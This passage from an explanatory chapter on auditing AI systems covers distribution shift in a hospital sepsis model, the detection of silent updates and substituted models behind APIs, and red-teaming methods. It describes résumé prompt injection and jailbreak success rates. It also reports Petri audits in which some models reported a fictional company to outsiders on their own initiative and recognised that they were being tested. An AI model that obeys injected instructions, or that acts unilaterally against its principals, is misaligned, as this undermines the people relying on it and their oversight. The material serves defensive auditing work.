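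Take any set of unlabelled patients, and a model that predicts "ill" or "well" for each.

1. Suppose that every prediction is correct. The model's accuracy is 100%.
2. Keep the same patients and predictions, but suppose that every true answer is the opposite. The accuracy is 0%.

The inputs and outputs are identical in both cases, so any detector that uses only these must give the same result. Collecting more unlabelled patient data does not help. Reversing only some of the true answers can produce any accuracy in between.

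An auditor without labels for the new patients can make an assumption about the type of shift. If p(y|x) has not changed, for example, the auditor can reweight old labelled cases to resemble the new patients, as long as the old data include similar people. But concept shift does change p(y|x), and the auditor cannot tell from unlabelled data whether that has happened.

A sepsis alarm shows how much depends on the assumption. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are correct is

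0.8 × π / (0.8 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π)),

where π is the prevalence, the share of patients with sepsis. When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, this share falls from 47% to 14%, although the model is as good as before at recognising sepsis. The last column shows a different change, in which prevalence stays at 10% but sensitivity falls to 24%.

| Per 1,000 patients | At first | Sepsis becomes rarer | The model gets worse |
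|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 | 24 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| All alarms | 170 | 114 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 | 76 |

Alarms fall from 170 to 114 in both situations, so counting them can't distinguish the two. An auditor who assumed label shift would solve 0.114 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), get a prevalence of 2%, and conclude that the model was fine. If the last column described the true situation, the auditor would overlook 76 missed patients.

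A small number of labels is enough to tell these situations apart. If a doctor reviews 20 random alarms and reports a problem when five or fewer are correct, the review will detect a fall in the share of correct alarms from 47% to 14% about 95% of the time, with a false-positive rate of about 4%. To find out which of the two changes has happened, the doctor must also review patients who set off no alarm. Among 100 such patients, the doctor would expect to find eight or nine missed cases if the model had got worse, but would usually find none if sepsis had become rarer.

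### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's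 Hospital Review). At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis (67%). About 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

Nobody had shown that the model ever did better at Michigan, so it would be wrong to call this drift. Part of the gap comes from what each side counted as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better and reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations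 of the first version. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, Michigan switched off the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the false alerts to dataset shift. They say the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift in the terms used here.

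Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the change in alerts. They compared the week three weeks before hospitals' first COVID-19 cases with the week three weeks after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

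The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so these figures do not show that it fell. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. If the 3,525 missing patients would have set off no alerts, their absence alone would have raised the share to 953 / 6,634, or 14%. The rest of the rise must come from new, sicker patients or from false alerts, and only checking which patients had bacterial sepsis could separate the two. The letter's claim of concept shift is plausible, but alert counts cannot confirm it.

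In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version outperformed the first at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
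|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital could not safely copy another's threshold, because the score that detects 60% of cases ranges from 14 to 37 across the hospitals in the table. MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but 20% of its flagged patients have sepsis, a smaller share than at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. If MetroHealth had Oregon's prevalence and kept its own specificity, its share would be about 50%.

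The last row matters for anyone relying on these results because the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model had a reliable score for them. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up almost a third of all cases.

### Late labels and alarms that change the answer

The labels needed to check a prediction arrive after it is made. In the four-site study, a patient counted as having sepsis if clinicians ordered a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period, and the patient's organ function worsened around the same time. A hospital can't apply that definition until days after an early alert. The résumé screener is a harder case, because an employer may need a year to judge the people it hired and never sees the work of those it rejected.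 A monitor can avoid these delays only by relying on the assumptions above.

Clinicians also act on alarms, which can distort the labels in both directions. If a nurse responds to an alarm and early treatment prevents sepsis, the records show a false alarm, which makes a useful model look inaccurate. An alarm may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alarm helps to create the label that counts it as correct.

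Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This suggests that switching versions did not change the labels much, but because both periods had alerts, the rates cannot show what the labels would have been without any. The comparison may also favour the new version, because only its alerts reached clinicians during the study while the old version ran silently.

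Running both versions silently would have been cleaner, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital adopting its first model can more easily run it without showing anyone the output, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest for new clinical settings, and so collect labels that the alerts have not influenced.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, and a model's accuracy is then a poor guide to how many patients it helps. How bad the problem looks depends on what an evaluation counts. The AUROCs in the table count each hospital visit once, but a nurse sees individual alerts. Staff at the four health systems would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second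 version when it counts patients and 0.62 when it counts predictions.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct remained low.

Shift detectors can cause the same fatigue among the people who monitor the model, because a hospital may test dozens of features every day. The hospital can correct for the number of tests, reserve urgent alerts for changes that a labelled sample has shown to be harmful, and review the rest once a month.

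### Monitoring in practice

Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis tool, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the poor results from Michigan.

National data are also limited. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but regulators have no central way to track how they perform in use, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). In August 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) expanded its problem-reporting network to capture AI errors and called for more data on them. Voluntary reports can reveal a dramatic failure, but they can miss a gradual fall in sensitivity because nobody connects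 the missed patients with the software.

On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. According to Yesil, the plan is to recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, so the first results are some way off. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged hospitals in the meantime to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Michigan had a committee with that authority in April 2020, which is partly why it could stop the alerts within weeks.

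### What US and EU rules require

US reporting rules require device manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but not to measure routinely whether a model is still accurate. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and finalising it is a priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Like all FDA guidance, the final version will contain recommendations rather than binding requirements. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices based on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how companies should monitor these devices after release (FDA, 2026), and the paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

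The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The Act lists hiring software as a high-risk use, so the duty will cover the résumé screener if the vendor sells it in the EU.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026, and the resulting regulation moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gave itself more time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Separate EU law already requires medical device manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance.

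Article 72 lets the provider rely on data from the organisations that use its system. Employers using the screener can supply applications and decisions, which are enough to detect a change in who applies or in selection rates. To learn whether the screener still picks the right people, the vendor would also need employers to assess some rejected applicants, for example by interviewing a random sample of them.

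## Detecting that the system itself has changed

An audit finding can also go out of date because the provider changes the system. A vendor might retrain the résumé screener, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives with every request) or install serving software that rounds numbers differently. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. Auditors can detect these changes by resending a fixed set of queries. The inputs stay the same, so a lasting difference in the answers must come from the system.

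Comparing a system's earlier and later answers can show that its outputs changed. To judge whether the change is harmful, the auditor also needs a measure of harm, such as accuracy on cases with known answers. Auditors usually need the provider's help to identify the cause.

### Behavioural shift auditing

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts testing by betting to this problem. The auditor needs a supply of prompts and a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The auditor's betting wealth starts at 1.

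1. Send the next prompt to the original version and to the current one, and score both answers. Call the scores b and b′.
2. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
3. If the wealth has reached 1/α, report a change.
4. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue.

Here φ is a neural network with output between −½ and ½. It learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of scores, so the test can detect a change in their spread as well as in their average. The tolerance ε is the largest difference between the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′) that the auditor will accept. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the usual limit on false positives still holds. But the tolerance slows detection, because gains from the bets have to offset the repeated division by e^ε, which for ε = 0.0038 divides the wealth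 by about 45 over a thousand prompts.

Outside auditors often cannot query the old version of a system after the provider replaces it, so they should save its answers during the original audit.

In the toxicity study, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. On unchanged models, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs, even after 4,000 prompts.

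They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They chose the 0.0038 tolerance above by measuring how far the scores moved when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. The test still detected the change in all five versions.

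For translation, ε was set to 0.0072, the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. Aya was the better translator, so an alarm does not necessarily mean the system has got worse.

The test can detect only changes that affect the chosen score. Richter and colleagues note that it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. The scoring tool can change too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, warns that a provider may replace the language model that does the scoring without notice. An auditor can check for this by rescoring a stored set of old answers before each test.

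### Comparing an endpoint with published weights

Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. An auditor can run the published weights and compare the answers with those from a company's endpoint, the address where customers send requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) did this with 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same character, and compared the two sources using maximum mean discrepancy.

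In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. At their 1% significance level, they would expect less than one false positive among the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

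### Cheaper checks, run more often

A single comparison cannot show when a system changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that running model equality testing hourly for a year would cost $146 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method. Their method sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the answer. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. They checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

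*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only a model's answers. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but if two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical variations can change which one it chooses. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it chooses the same token every time. To find prompts that produce these near-ties, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each and kept those that gave different answers.

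They then sent each of five such prompts three times a day. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one prompt 25% of the time, but to all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. The auditor may have to find new prompts after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this step by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

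### Substituted models

A reseller can save money by advertising an expensive model and serving a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 187 research papers that used these services, so some published findings may describe a different model from the one they name.

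They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services with LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and identifies the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of them, the closest match was not the advertised model. In trials with known substitutions, LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model, while model equality testing missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

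Detection is harder if the provider replaces only some answers, because honest providers also choose different temperatures, penalise repetition and add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test that allows for this. The test uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how improbable each answer is, fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb differences in settings, and counts the answers that remain highly improbable.

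With 200 requests, of which about 20 went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. Model equality testing, recalibrated to tolerate the same legitimate variation, never detected substitution of 10% of requests in the comparisons.

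A provider can also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that the new model imitates the style of the earlier turns. A text classifier detected DeepSeek being passed off as Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had handled the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when it took over one that Sonnet had begun. For Claude Haiku, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

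Long conversations can also cause an audit to wrongly flag an honest provider. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with reference answers from new ones, model equality testing rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of trials for each of the nine models tested. An auditor can avoid this by sending the same conversation to the official model several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out from the official replies. On two commercial models, this method caught 81% of substitutions after four audited turns, with a false-positive rate of 5.6%.

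### Whether the change is harmful

A change in a system's outputs can easily look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is about chance, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability.

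Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow requests to reason step by step. If another prompt restores the accuracy, the model still has the ability. Either way, the change harmed any company whose product relied on the old prompt. OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, so the study is not evidence of a secret update.

The size of a change in outputs does not reliably predict harm. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that the distance between two endpoints' answers correlated only moderately with the difference in their coding accuracy (R² = 0.39). A substitute may do almost as well as the advertised model on some tasks. The model one service offered as GPT-4o-mini resembled the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen directly, it scored 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 44.6%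 for the real GPT-4o-mini, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.3%, compared with 14.4%.

### Finding the cause

The largest fall in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues highlight has no clear explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical licensing questions correctly through Google's official service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers could have served a different model that LLMmap failed to recognise, used different settings or had a technical fault.

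Providers may not help explain suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of them about such changes in the log-probability study, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. But Together AI's public changelog did explain one of the eight changes in the study of near-tied tokens. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter one.

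Sometimes even the provider struggles to find the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributed a decline in some of Claude's answers that August and September to three bugs. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token, an error that an earlier workaround had hidden.

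Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

An outside auditor could easily have missed the first bug too. If 0.8% of requests are affected, there is about a 20% chance that a sample of 200 independent requests will include no affected ones. But requests to this system were not independent, because follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. An auditor who sent all 200 in one conversation might have seen no affected answers, or almost only affected ones. Spreading the queries over accounts, regions and times of day would reduce this problem.

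### Version records and signed identifiers

A reliable version record would let an auditor learn of a change without sending any queries. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered version names, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed version. The general name "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that an answer came from the version described in its safety evaluation.

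The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model with a content hash, a short code that is calculated from the version's files and changes if any of them change. An auditor can record the hash and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall say this lets the auditor verify that the two versions are identical, but an outsider still has to trust that Replicate runs the version it names.

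A provider could also attach to each answer a digital signature that covers the time and the hashes of the model, system prompt, filters and serving software. The auditor could then prove what the provider had claimed about a particular answer and see which component had changed. The hashes would have to cover more than the weights, since Anthropic's bugs were in the software that routed requests and chose tokens.

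A signature alone cannot prove that the named version produced the answer, because a dishonest provider could sign a false statement. Secure hardware that certifies which software it is running would provide stronger evidence. Cryptographic proofs could do the same without special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

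None of these records would show whether a change was harmful, so the auditor would still need to repeat the relevant tests. That may be difficult, because six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing. They also propose requiring providers to carry out a full re-evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals, update documentation after a measurable drift in answers, and disclose changes to components such as the system prompt. A provider could keep its answers to known test prompts stable while other answers drift, so they suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some of them secret.

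## Continuous adversarial testing: searching for failures

In continuous adversarial testing, the auditor searches for inputs that make the system fail and repeats the search as the system changes. The search can find failures that only unusual inputs trigger, which a name swap or a typo test can miss because the auditor chooses its inputs in advance.

AI developers usually call this search for failures red teaming, a name that comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), red pieces stood for the enemy in a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

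The two most common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it is supposed to refuse. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé as a line of white text.

### The testing cycle

For the résumé screener, the cycle might go like this:

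1. Define the failure and the attacker. The failure could be shortlisting someone who lacks a required licence, and the attacker an applicant who can edit only his own résumé.
2. Search. People, automated testers or both submit résumés, and use each decision to choose the next attempt.
3. Judge the outputs. A person or another model decides whether each one meets the definition of failure.
4. Fix the problem. The vendor might retrain the model, or strip invisible text from résumés before the model sees them.
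5. Retest. The auditor tries the original attack, variations on it, and ordinary résumés. A filter that rejected every résumé with unusual formatting would stop the attack but also turn away honest applicants.
6. Keep the case as a regression test, which the vendor runs on every later version to check that the old failure has not come back.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that without the later steps, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". But regression tests only cover failures that someone has already found. A vendor can train its model to pass them, and the model may still fail when an applicant words the hidden instruction differently.

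The organisers of one public competition tried to protect their test cases from this problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, covering 41 prohibited behaviours. The organisers published the testing software but kept most of the attacks private, and they run the full benchmark for others on request. They also gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. This helps the companies fix weaknesses, but their later scores could overstate their resistance to new attacks.

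### Petri, an automated auditor

Searching by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use one model to test another. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, does this with three models: a target, an auditor that talks to it, and a judge. It needs no access to the target's weights. An audit has four stages:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. One of the built-in seeds tests whether the target flatters a user who is having a manic episode.
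2. The auditor invents the details, writes the target's system prompt and plays the user. It can also create imaginary tools and make up the results they return. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach.
3. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery, citing the messages behind each score.
4. People read the most worrying transcripts.

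Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which documents the current version, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. Each conversation can run up to 30 turns by default. The auditor can roll back the conversation, so a single audit may contain several attempts at the same failure.

In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models given broad autonomy inside an imaginary company tried to report its wrongdoing to outsiders, occasionally even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. To help explain this behaviour, the researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. The behaviour was consistently affected by how much freedom the prompt gave the model, whether the company's leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was.

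Scores from a tool like this are easy to overinterpret. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds once on every target, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 conversations per target. The 1,086 scores per target come from only 181 scenarios, so they are far from independent. Anthropic also warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour at all, so a deception score of 0.05 does not mean that a model deceives 5% of its users.

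The auditor can also invent details so implausible that the target recognises the test. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together with more realistic seeds, it reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities for bad behaviour harder to spot, and some targets missed them. A lower score for bad behaviour could therefore mean that the target missed the opportunity.

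In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' realism win rate, a measure of how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The targets' rate of cheating on coding tasks did not change significantly.

Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score in the first trial. Anthropic has an obvious credibility problem when its own tool ranks its own model first. Petri 2.0 used auditors and judges from more than one company, and Anthropic has since handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see Petri's results as neutral. To study how many real flaws Petri misses, researchers plant flaws on purpose.

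### How many tries an attack success rate allows

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour. The number means little unless the report also gives the number of tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The same system therefore has a success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether the attacker gets one try or 100.

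Independence often fails, and an average of 1% can hide very different situations:

| What produces the 1% average | Requests that succeed within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on each try | 63% |
| Half the requests have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One request in 100 always works, the rest never do | 1% |

Repeating an attempt also achieves little if the system nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider blocks after ten attempts will do worse. An auditor should therefore measure success over 100 attempts directly, or at least estimate the chance of success separately for each request.

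In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that an influential comparison of two jailbreak methods gave them unequal numbers of tries. One method had a success rate of 89% with 392 tries at each request, and the other had a rate of 31% with one try. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

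Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition by sending each of 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power can come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack show that it beats simple repetition.

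### Errors by the judge

If α is the true success rate, the rate that an auditor can expect to report is

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs from each. These error rates reproduce it:

| | System A | System B |
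|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about its answers. This can happen in practice. An earlier study reported that its judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

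False alarms matter most when real successes are rare or the number of tries is large. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent. If each request gets 100 tries and one flagged output counts as a successful attack, the measured success rate will be about 63% for a system that never failed. A person should therefore check the outputs behind the reported successes, or a random sample of them.

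Some requests labeled "harmful" are harmless. One of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. A high success rate on such a list may show that a model answers reasonable questions.

### Fixed and adaptive testers

Real attackers study a defence and change tactics, so testing it only against a fixed list of old attacks can miss failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In Pan and colleagues' tests with medical questions, an adaptive attacker also did far more damage than a fixed change.

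*The Attacker Moves Second* also includes a contest for human attackers, covering ten models and five defences. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so contestants had a reason to keep searching after the first success. To win, an attack had to achieve the attacker's goal while the agent still completed the user's task. Automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal, so the main results use that easier standard for both human and automated attacks.

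A good success rate also doesn't show which part of a system deserves the credit. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails, separate programs that block harmful requests before they reach a model. In their main comparison, they counted how many of a system's refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model behind it:

| What the guardrail could read | Its share of all refusals |
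|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

A guardrail in real use would not receive the plain request in the last row, but Zhang and colleagues found that published testing software can accidentally send it to the guardrail. The split between refusals by the guardrail and by the model matters when a vendor replaces the model and keeps the guardrail. If the old model made most of the refusals, the earlier success rate is weak evidence of how the new combination will perform.

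### Adaptive audits with a statistical guarantee

An auditor who goes wherever a system looks weakest, and stops once convinced, may examine only 10 to 50 cases. Their average score is not an estimate of the system's performance in ordinary use. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a search can establish. They test two opposing hypotheses:

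- The model's null is that the system achieves at least a target score q, on average, in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the total.
- The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will settle on groups where the system scores below q.

Rejecting the model's null shows that the system performs poorly on at least one group, while rejecting the auditor's null shows that it has passed this particular audit.

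Both tests use betting, like Chugg and colleagues' fairness test. To bet against the model's null, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it at random and multiplies the wealth by

P(result, if the average score is q − δ) / P(result, if the average score is q),

where δ is the shortfall that the auditor expects. As in the fairness test, a wealth of 20 is enough to reject the null at the 5% level. The auditor may switch groups after every case.

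Zhou and colleagues tried the method on software that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. They set q at 0.83. Suppose an auditor suspects a few related categories and expects only 60% of the answers there to be right. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.17 ≈ 2.35, and each right answer by 0.60/0.83 ≈ 0.72. Eight wrong answers and eleven right ones bring the wealth to about 26, so 19 cases are enough. The same bet on cases from all 28 categories would usually reduce the wealth, because only 12% of those answers are wrong.

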